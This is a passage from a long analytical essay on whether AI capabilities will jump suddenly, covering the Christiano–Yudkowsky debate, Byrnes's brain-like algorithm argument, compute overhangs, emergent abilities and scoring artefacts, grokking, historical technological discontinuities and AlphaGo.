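Christiano's main reply to Yudkowsky is that a slightly worse version usually comes first. If it is worth raising a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was probably worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it. In the 2021 exchange he said that models become more useful fairly smoothly with each doubling in size or year of research. On this view, a jump is likely only if nobody builds the first version until it would already be a very big deal, and he thought people would build it somewhat earlier. He also said that things are easier to improve when nobody has spent much money on them. A well-funded team can leap ahead in a neglected field, as DeepMind did at the board game Go, but he expected AGI to emerge from an industry that had invested trillions of dollars in research.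 He did not find the comparison with chimpanzees persuasive, because evolution wasn't trying to make them useful, as developers are with AI.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* divides historical jumps in a similar way. Some occur because a technology can't work until several pieces are in place, as with a nuclear chain reaction. Others occur because so few people are working on a problem that one group can make several breakthroughs quickly. Powered flight had some of both, since few people were working on it and there are few intermediate stages between a glider and an aeroplane. More usually, a technology improves through many separate inventions, as guns did after starting out worse than crossbows. On this account, a jump to AGI would have to resemble the chain reaction, because many people will work on a technology that valuable.

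Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden advances that could have come many years earlier. The exceptions he offers are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the 2025 "torpedo" baseball bat, which is thickest closer to the hands than usual, and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also points to the theory of cause and effect, which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and the proof may be elegant.

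The suitcase and the bat are weak evidence, since nobody was spending billions of dollars on luggage or bats. The mathematical examples are better, because many clever people had tried hard and more money might not have helped much. Byrnes could also say that enormous spending on language models doesn't mean anyone has searched the alternatives thoroughly. But he notes that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. That suggests the idea is hard to find, and the answer to a hard problem may have many parts.

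Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, makes this objection in a comment on Byrnes's post. He says language models also have a simple core, which a thirty-page guide could explain, and they still took many years of research. He expects the first versions of a brain-like algorithm to be inefficient. People would run them on huge clusters of chips, combine them with language models and train them on human data, all of which would make progress smoother. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research with a machine far bigger than a gaming card more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on such a card.

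A second commenter draws a similar conclusion from evolution. Natural selection moves in small steps, so if the brain relies on twenty innovations, each was probably useful when it appeared. Researchers might find them one at a time and get a better AI after each. Someone else replies that this depends on the order of discovery. Each historical steam engine worked, but a person who copies the pieces of a modern one in the wrong order may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. The same could happen to researchers who try to copy a finished brain, and Clune's second phase is most likely to end with a jump in that case.

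Byrnes replies that a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the new approach do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't see what that would be. Greenblatt suggests that the first version could be inefficient. If it needs a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, researchers may need a long time to remove that inefficiency. This seems plausible, since inefficient first versions are common in engineering, but nobody has seen the algorithm yet.

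### What a hundredfold gain is worth

The third premise depends on the size of the compute overhang. Suppose an idea makes training 100 times more efficient. A laboratory that has enough compute for a run of 10²⁷ operations can get results that would have needed 10²⁹ with the old method. It only has to wait for the next training run, which might take a few months.

How many years of progress this jump equals depends on how quickly efficiency was already improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given level of capability, through better algorithms or data. If that compute was already falling by a factor of 3 a year, a hundredfold gain equals about 4.2 years of progress, because 3^4.2 is about 100. At a factor of 6 a year, it equals about 2.6 years, and at a factor of 60, about 1.1 years.

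The lowest of these rates comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 results on two standard tests of text prediction from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. Their 90 per cent interval runs from 2 to 22 months, so the hundredfold idea could be worth between 1.1 and 12 years of progress. The method also leaves out progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, as MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, acknowledged when it publicised the work. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year. The sixfold rate is simply a value between the published estimates.

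The sixtyfold rate is the top of a range of 16 to 60 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, largely drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with far less compute. Even if the figure is right, it measures how fast developers catch up with a level already reached. It is therefore a poor measure of a jump at the frontier, and a rate of 3 or 4 seems more suitable.

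Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks even those rates are too high for the learning algorithm itself. Apart from the transformer and the choice of good settings for it, he credits changes to the core algorithm since 2018 with less than a tenfold gain, or about 30 per cent a year. At that pace, a hundredfold idea would equal about 18 years of progress. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, better use of the hardware and double counting. For example, a small model called nanochat matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, but costs $73 to train instead of $43,000, a reduction of about 600 times. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from running it more efficiently and 8 from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but the division is his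 guess, and he says he has no experience of training language models.

He sees this history as mild support for a sudden takeoff. If researchers quickly get close to the best an approach can do, a new approach won't need decades of refinement. But language models also needed years of growth in data and hardware. Byrnes replies that a brain-like algorithm would need little of either, but that is one of the claims in dispute.

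A hundredfold idea would be unusual by any of these estimates. Amodei says the improvements AI companies find are often about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. A hundredfold idea would equal two tenfold ones combined. That would be a large jump, but it wouldn't produce superintelligence unless the old methods were already within a few years of it.

### How far existing hardware could take it

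Byrnes has a much larger gain in mind. GPT-4, the leading language model trained in 2022, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Training a system with a thousandth of that, 2 × 10²², would take ten data-centre chips a little over three weeks if each performed 10¹⁵ operations per second. A run of 10²⁷ operations uses enough compute to train 50,000 such systems, or perhaps one far larger system. A 50,000-fold gain equals nearly ten years of progress at threefold a year. This conversion doesn't strictly apply to Byrnes's case, because he thinks language models would never reach the same level, however much compute they used. Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar disagreement in 2021. Christiano proposed measuring progress by how fast the compute needed for a task falls, and Yudkowsky replied that this would be interesting to know but was not obviously relevant to anything important.

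The overhang matters because getting from human level to far above it might take a lot of compute. For Go, Greenblatt puts a skilled player about 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above it. For AI in general, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to add about 1.2 standard deviations at the level of top human experts. At that rate, crossing a similar gap of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 38,000 times as much compute. Byrnes's 50,000-fold overhang would cover that immediately. If the first version already needed the world's largest cluster, as Greenblatt expects, there would be no overhang. Even if the largest runs grew fourfold a year, a 38,000-fold increase would take more than seven years. Better algorithms would shorten that, but the first system would still spend a long time at roughly human level.

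An idea could also have a larger effect because it came late. Gundlach and colleagues found that some innovations become more valuable as training runs grow. According to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of their work, these innovations account for most of the efficiency gains of the past decade. The main example is the transformer, which replaced the LSTM, an older architecture that processes text one word at a time. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, also worked best at large scale. The model's final training run used about an eleventh of the chip-hours of Llama 3.1-405B, on less powerful chips.

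Researchers introduced the transformer when training runs were small, so much of its advantage arrived gradually as the runs grew. If they had found it only after today's data centres existed, the whole advantage would have come at once. Another idea whose advantage grows with scale could therefore cause a much larger jump now than the transformer did in 2017. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such ideas as weak evidence against predicting future algorithmic progress from the past. Such ideas also make Byrnes's small group less likely to succeed, because an idea that is valuable only in huge training runs may look unremarkable on ten chips.

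### What the missing part would have to be like

The argument succeeds only if four conditions hold. More compute, human help and language models must all be poor substitutes for the missing part, since otherwise people could build useful systems without it and finding it would add less. The part must work well almost as soon as it works at all. Its first good version must use only a small fraction of the available hardware, and a large industry must have missed it until then. If each condition had an even chance, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. They are probably not independent, since a simple and efficient algorithm hidden in the cortex would make several of them true together. A jump by this route is therefore a serious possibility. The human brain proves that the algorithm exists, but it doesn't make a jump the likely outcome, because it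 is little evidence of how many separate discoveries it would take to reproduce the algorithm.

Some evidence would clearly count against Byrnes's argument. If language models began to run whole companies without human help, general intelligence would not need the part Byrnes thinks these models lack. If researchers added ideas from the brain one by one and each improved existing systems a little, the parts would look more like substitutes than complements. It would also count against him if a new approach first overtook language models on the largest clusters and then took years to become cheap. Years without a jump would be much weaker evidence, because Byrnes expects the new algorithm to remain obscure until shortly before it becomes superhuman.

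## Do large models gain abilities abruptly as they are scaled up?

Byrnes expects a jump to come from an algorithm that nobody has found yet. But language models might also jump in capability simply because somebody trains a larger one. The main reason to doubt this is that their average error falls very predictably as they grow, following formulas called scaling laws.

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. Its loss is a measure of its average error, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula:

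L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. Researchers fit the other values to existing training runs. The constant e is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since even that model could not predict every next word. If α were 0.3, using ten times as many weights would halve the second term.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that these curves hold over a more than ten-millionfold range of scale. But the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. If a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 5, the average falls by only 0.00005, which is too little to notice on the curve.

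Many abrupt gains in ability can also add up to a smooth fall in a model's overall loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes a hypothesis that models learn separate units of ability, each perhaps suddenly. On this hypothesis, some units are useful far more often than others, so the model learns them at different times and the overall loss falls smoothly.

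### Abilities that appeared at a certain size

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They plotted published results for several families of models against training compute. On eight tasks, with results drawn from five model families, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and clearly better above it.

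GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until its training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with 10²² operations or fewer scored no better than chance on average, while some with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did substantially better. Some techniques also worked only above a certain size. For example, getting a model to write out its reasoning before answering did not help until training compute reached about 10²³.

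One of the eight tasks, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers thought the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and suggested trying a different design. Google then trained PaLM, which has the same basic design, with about eight times as much compute, and it beat chance. GPT-3's developers had suspected the design when the model was merely too small, and Byrnes could be making the same mistake about language models and general intelligence.

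### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and the model gets credit only if all five are right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As models grow, p can rise smoothly while p⁵ stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and his colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the formula roughly matched what they found.

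They tested the explanation on four versions of GPT-3, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens somebody would have to change, add or delete to correct them, the models improved gradually with size. They also generated more test questions, because a test with 100 questions can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1 per cent from zero. With enough questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

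Many of the reported emergent abilities came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92 per cent of these appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately. They took image-recognition networks that improved gradually with size and gave them credit only for labelling several images correctly in a row. The ability then seemed to appear suddenly.

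An article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, concluded that AGI would be foreseeable. The researchers themselves wrote only that some reported emergent abilities seemed to be mirages, and that language models might still have genuine ones.

### A job with thirty steps

Even if the jump disappears under a different scoring rule, it may matter to somebody who needs the whole task done. If a job has 30 steps and any mistake ruins the result, an AI that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the job about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Its success rate rises to about 21 per cent if it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and to about 74 per cent at 99 per cent.

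If the error rate per step halves every year, from 20 to 10 to 5 per cent, the success rate on the whole job rises from 0.1 to 4 to 21 per cent. The second gain is about 17 points, roughly four times the first. Measured in completed jobs, the AI has made about four years of progress at the previous year's pace in a single year, although the error rate per step has followed its old trend exactly.

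An abrupt gain can matter in practice even if it is an effect of measurement. To a customer who needs a working program, an AI that succeeds 75% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 4% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best score arguably depends on what people want. Their critique is more useful as advice to forecasters, who could see the rise in completed jobs coming years in advance by tracking the error rate per step.

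How abrupt the change is for the user depends on whether a partly correct result is useful. If a person checks the work, greater accuracy saves labour steadily. On a 30-step job, an AI that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time leaves an average of three mistakes to fix. At 95 per cent it leaves one and a half, and at 99 per cent about one mistake in every three jobs. If an automatic test can recognise a correct result, the AI can try again. Even if it completes the whole job correctly only 4 per cent of the time, it has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. The steep rise in whole-job success therefore matters most for long tasks that the AI has to get right at the first attempt, without supervision.

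An AI might also learn to correct its own mistakes. If it corrected half of them, its reliability per step would rise from 90 to 95 per cent, and its success rate on the job from 4 to 21 per cent. The same skill would help with almost every other long job, so learning it abruptly would have a much broader effect than abruptly learning to add four-digit numbers.

### What scoring doesn't explain

A score may improve smoothly because it measures something other than the ability in question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this objection to one of Schaeffer's alternatives, the Brier score, which penalises the gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100 per cent on option A gets an average penalty of 1.5. A model that always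 puts 25 per cent on each option gets 0.75, half the penalty, although both models do no better than chance at picking the right answer.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes that work's main finding that abilities appear when the loss falls to a certain tipping point, which remains even when abilities are measured with continuous scores. If so, scaling laws can help predict when a planned model will reach a known tipping point, but they can't reveal the tipping point for an ability that no model has yet shown.

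Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some but not all of the reported cases. Researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in the internal workings of networks during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, in small language models.

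Some supposedly emergent abilities may be a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the model's use of worked examples in the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends comparing results with and without such examples, and checking whether a jump still appears when the scoring method or test questions change.

### Identical models with different luck

Chance also affects what a model learns. Training starts from random weights and usually presents the data in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Developers usually train only one large model of each size, so they don't find out what another seed would have produced.

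Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks of each size, varying only the random seed. In one experiment, 200 networks of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks formed two distinct groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring had not created them.

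As the networks grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, but the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually, with one exception. No network below a certain size succeeded, and at that size a group of successful ones appeared quite suddenly. Most networks of that size still failed, and the most common result changed only at larger sizes.

This could mislead a developer. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent at four successive sizes. A laboratory that trains one model of each size will see the skill appear all at once. The first success is most likely at the third size (38 per cent), but there is a 37 per cent chance that it comes earlier. Another laboratory using the same methods might get the skill one size earlier or later.

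*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar randomness in small language models trained on ordinary text. The study used Pythia, a family of open models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once in the prompt. Models learned this abruptly and at different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

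When the model suddenly improved, its attention also began to favour different earlier tokens. The researchers took a copy of the model from just before the gain and replaced its attention patterns in at most 16 places with those from just after, which recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model already had nearly everything it needed, much like Yudkowsky's machine without its last gear, though the missing part here was for one very simple task.

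These experiments used small models because nobody can afford to train the largest ones dozens of times. The biggest Pythia model in the study has less than 1/400 as many weights as GPT-3. Larger models learned the same task more reliably, so chance may matter little for skills that are easy for a model of a given size. It could still matter for skills that the largest models can only just learn, which are the most likely to surprise people.

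### Grokking

The best-understood case of sudden learning is grokking, in which a network masters its training examples early, keeps failing on new ones for a long time, and then quickly learns to solve those too. The standard example is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour dial. The network sees the answers to some of the possible sums and has to work out the rest.

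Barez and colleagues recount that researchers took apart networks that had grokked this task and found that the networks added numbers using trigonometric identities. Knowing what to look for, the researchers then examined snapshots from earlier in training. The mechanism for the general method had developed gradually while the score on new sums stayed flat. The score shot up when that mechanism was complete and the one used to memorise answers disappeared.

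One explanation is that training usually penalises large weights, and the general method can produce the same answers with smaller weights than memorising needs. This explanation predicted that a network could go back from the general method to memorising under some conditions, and experiments confirmed this.

A progress measure is a quantity inside the network that rises before the network's behaviour changes. It could give a warning while every ordinary test score is still flat. So far, researchers have nearly always found these measures in hindsight, by studying a finished network and then going back to its earlier snapshots. Barez and colleagues say that predictions made in advance remain rare, and that developers shouldn't rely on these warning signs until somebody has tested them by making such predictions.

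It is also unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Grokking experiments repeat a small set of examples many times, whereas language models are trained on much more data with far less repetition. Barez and colleagues report that nobody has shown that the numerical results hold for language models.

Two other findings are looser parallels. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. They separated the pairs whose key phrase had appeared in a given stretch of the training text from those where it had not. For five grammatical phenomena, the models generalised to the second group only after a delay. In other experiments that Barez and colleagues describe, a model's factual knowledge stopped improving while the parts of the network that recall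 facts were forming, and then improved rapidly. These results make hidden progress in large models plausible, but they give little indication of how big the resulting gains would be.

### One surprising skill or a general jump?

Training on text has produced unexpected abilities. GPT-3's developers did not expect scale alone to solve Word in Context, and on the usual tests, small models showed little sign of being able to do three-digit arithmetic. But a surprise on one task doesn't refute Clune's claim that training on text would never suddenly produce a general intelligence.

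Many skills would have to arrive together for general ability to jump. Suppose general ability consists of 1,000 skills, each arriving overnight at a random time over ten years. About 100 would arrive in a typical year and 8 in a typical month. Each might surprise somebody, but the total would rise steadily. It would jump only if many skills depended on the same missing part.

Some parts of a model do have broad effects. An induction head is a piece of a model's attention that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. After the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C, because C followed the first A B. In one set of models that Barez and colleagues discuss, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which helps with almost everything a language model does. The loss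 curve showed only a small bump during this period.

MMLU seemed to show a broad jump at a much larger scale, because the average score across its 57 subjects rose well above chance. Wei and colleagues thought a model might need to reach a certain size to answer questions across so many fields. Zhao and colleagues point to a simpler skill, answering in multiple-choice format. They randomized the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and retrained 80 copies on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions.

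When questions made up 10 per cent of the mix, some copies of a model with half a billion weights scored close to zero because they did not produce valid answers, while the rest scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. All 80 copies of a model three times as large scored around 25 per cent or better. Learning the format can therefore raise a model's scores in dozens of subjects at once, even if the model learns nothing about law or medicine.

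A more important shared skill, such as catching one's own mistakes, could cause a real jump across many long tasks, so Clune's premise is too strong as a claim about what is possible. But the broad skills that researchers have seen appear abruptly are basic ones, such as continuing a pattern or answering in the right format, which fairly small models can learn. No result here shows a large model suddenly becoming competent at most intellectual work.

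### Predicting abilities before a training run

Developers can predict the loss of a planned model quite well from smaller runs, but its abilities are harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that test accuracy often follows a simple curve in training compute under controlled conditions. The curve often fails in realistic settings, where developers use different data and methods to refine their models after the main training run. The paper therefore estimates the best performance attainable with a given amount of compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* instead trains a neural network to extrapolate from the records of open training runs, but still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

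Researchers may be able to detect an ability before it appears by itself. A small model given some extra training on a task may acquire an ability that ordinary training would produce only in a larger model. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Snell and colleagues that measures how this effect varies with the amount of extra training data. The method uses only small models to predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, this would give developers about a year's notice.

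Researchers can predict a model's rare behaviour by extrapolating from how the finished model responds to a small sample of requests. Barez and colleagues report that this works for up to a thousand times as many requests, including requests for help with dangerous chemistry. A company can use this method to anticipate such behaviour before releasing a model, but not before training it.

Even good predictions about a trained model can go out of date if people discover better ways to use it, as they did when they began asking models to write out their reasoning. Most of these methods also require somebody to choose the ability and devise a test for it in advance, so they would be of little help with an ability that nobody had thought to test.

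## How often has human-led progress in AI come in jumps?

Most of the arguments so far rest on claims about how intelligence works, which are hard to check. A more modest approach is to count how often past technologies have jumped, whatever the cause, and ask whether AI has been any different.

The debate about takeoff relies heavily on AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020. The investigation collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly and looked for historical data on them. It ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the temperatures at which materials superconduct.

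For each new record, the AI Impacts researchers calculated how many years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years it actually took. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and now reaches 800. It has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted only jumps of at least ten years, and called those of a hundred years or more large. Many of the trends were noisy or had few data points, so one researcher also judged whether each jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. The researchers called the jumps that met this test robust.

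They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, which came from 63 separate events. Of these jumps, 39 were large, but only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. The ten also include the Pyramid of Djoser, the George Washington Bridge and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

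These sizes depend heavily on what the researchers measured. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The sizes also depend on which curve the researchers fit to past data. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the earlier data fit a curve that gets steeper and steeper, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Measuring jumps in AI involves the same choice of curve, because AI progress has been speeding up.

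### Rare in time, less rare in progress

About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this figure is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of these would prove large and robust on closer study, which leaves 4 in 50. A commenter found this estimate reasonable but possibly too high.

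*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports two rates for the AI Impacts trends. A trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years on average, or a 1 per cent chance per decade. Yet such jumps made up about 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend, because each one was so large. The first rate is relevant to whether AI will jump in the next few years, while the second is more relevant to whether AI will pass the human level during a jump. Both rates are probably too high for an ordinary technology, but 14 per cent is too large to treat as zero.

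Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships. These 16 trends had 4.6 jumps each on average, against 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends measured something close to the product's whole purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and none of them had a large jump. If AI is similar, scores on particular tests should jump more often than overall usefulness.

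The Atlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete with ships on this route until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When they reached that range in 1919, the transatlantic speed record jumped because it reflected sixteen years of gains all at once. Grace suggests that people could have predicted a similar jump from intercontinental missiles in 1957 by tracking the speed and range of rockets. An AI method that cannot yet compete with language models might overtake them in the same way, which would most surprise people who track only the best existing systems.

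A jump often marked the start of a faster trend. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. In 1987, for example, a new kind of superconductor reached a temperature 140 years ahead of the trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4.

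AI Impacts looked at two trends in AI itself. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest persuaded many researchers to adopt neural networks, was less than ten years ahead of the trend, though that trend was based on only two years of results. The largest jump in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 came in 2008 and put them about four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used ratings from games on standard hardware, which leaves out special machines such as Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997.

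AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no argument for a large jump in AI convincing enough to raise the estimate above the low base rate, though it calls the question open. Large here means a century of progress. AI Impacts would not count a five-year jump, but in AI a jump of that size could easily take governments and companies by surprise.

### Smooth in relation to what?

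Google DeepMind has built part of its safety plan on this record. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as compute, data and research effort increase. If so, the company could test its safety methods on each generation of models and find flaws in the methods before the next generation arrives. They think that if AI went in one step from a chatbot to a system that could replace all human work, the developers would very probably have overlooked some major problem.

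They cite AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare. They argue that this is to be expected in a field with thousands of researchers and billions of dollars, because the work divides into many smaller problems and a breakthrough on one leaves the rest unsolved. Researchers also tend to find the easiest big gains first.

They also cite results from language models. On two broad collections of tasks, BIG-Bench and MMLU, researchers could predict a model's average score to within 20 percentage points from models with a tenth of the compute. Another group predicted average error on 17 tasks to within one point, from models with a twentieth of the compute. A third group analysed eight standard benchmarks and found that a single factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of compute.

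The first of these results is weaker support than it sounds, since an error of 20 points can be the difference between failing an exam and passing it comfortably. But if a model went from guessing to near-perfect scores on most tasks, the prediction would be off by far more than 20 points. Even on single tasks, Shah and his co-authors found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90 per cent in one step. One was GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems. Another was GPT-4 on a task chosen because larger models tended to do worse at it. Both steps involved an unusually large increase in compute, roughly tenfold.

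The assumption leaves room for a very fast takeoff, because it concerns inputs rather than calendar time. If AI systems took over most AI research and the amount of research done each month rose a hundredfold, capabilities could improve as much in a month as they previously did in eight years. Progress would still be continuous in Shah and colleagues' sense. They accept that automated research could well cause a large jump relative to calendar time. They also make an exception for a fundamental change in how people build AI, which would force them to rethink their approach anyway. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would presumably qualify, and an AI-GA might too. Their claim of continuity therefore applies mainly to the methods that developers use now.

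### How far ahead of its time was AlphaGo?

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is the case people most often dispute. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. It belongs on Clune's manual path because, although it learned partly by playing against itself, people chose its neural networks, combined them with a search through possible moves, and added some hand-made features.

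Much of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written before the match with Lee, writes that the largest version used 280 graphics chips and 1,920 ordinary processors, far more than any earlier Go program on record. A version with one graphics chip and 48 processors was only slightly better than the best existing programs. Changing only the hardware raised the rating from about 2,200 for the weakest version to well over 3,000 for the strongest, roughly from amateur to professional level.

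DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. Other programs had already begun to improve quickly with the help of neural networks. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years. He was off by only about a year. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early, and might not have been early at all if the trend had accounted for the extra money, data and hardware.

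When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2021, Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's Go program was five or six years ahead of schedule, then raised his estimate as he worked through the numbers. He noted that computer Go had been improving by about 200 rating points a year, and that DeepMind's best program in 2017 was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in 5 years, which put it 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and a little more because games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in strength, which left seven to nine years. His best guess overall was ten.

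Yudkowsky distrusted Christiano's earlier calculation, which measured progress in handicap stones, because somebody could have chosen that unit in hindsight to make the past look predictable. He thought going from a good amateur to a top professional in four years was an enormous leap.

Even on Christiano's figures, AlphaGo and its successors would just reach AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. So human-designed AI has produced at least one sizeable jump, in the kind of neglected field where Christiano would expect one. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on language models, so a similar jump is less likely to come from them than from an obscure rival to them.

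The apparent size of a jump also depends on who is looking. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks how many trial versions a laboratory goes through for each system it publishes. People inside DeepMind may have watched AlphaGo improve week by week, while everybody else saw two or three results. A secretive laboratory could therefore surprise the rest of the world even if it saw steady progress internally.

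### A broad measure since 2023

Go is one game, and a jump in general ability should appear on a broader measure. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The score has no natural unit, but researchers can use its growth rate to convert a gain into months of progress.

In June 2024, the best score was 130.0. In September, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that had learned to reason at length before answering, raised it to 135.9. The earlier trend was about 8 points a year, so the gain of 5.9 points equals about nine months of progress. Only three months had passed, so the jump was about six months by AI Impacts' method.

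The full version of o1 followed in December with 142.3, a gain of 12.3 points since June. That was about eighteen months of progress in six, which put the frontier a year ahead of the old trend. The jump looks larger if the trend is measured from GPT-4, which scored 125.8 in March 2023. The record rose only 4.2 points in the fifteen months between then and June 2024, and at that pace o1 was about three years early. The longer trend is probably fairer, because GPT-4 was itself a big advance and measuring from a high point makes the following months look slow.

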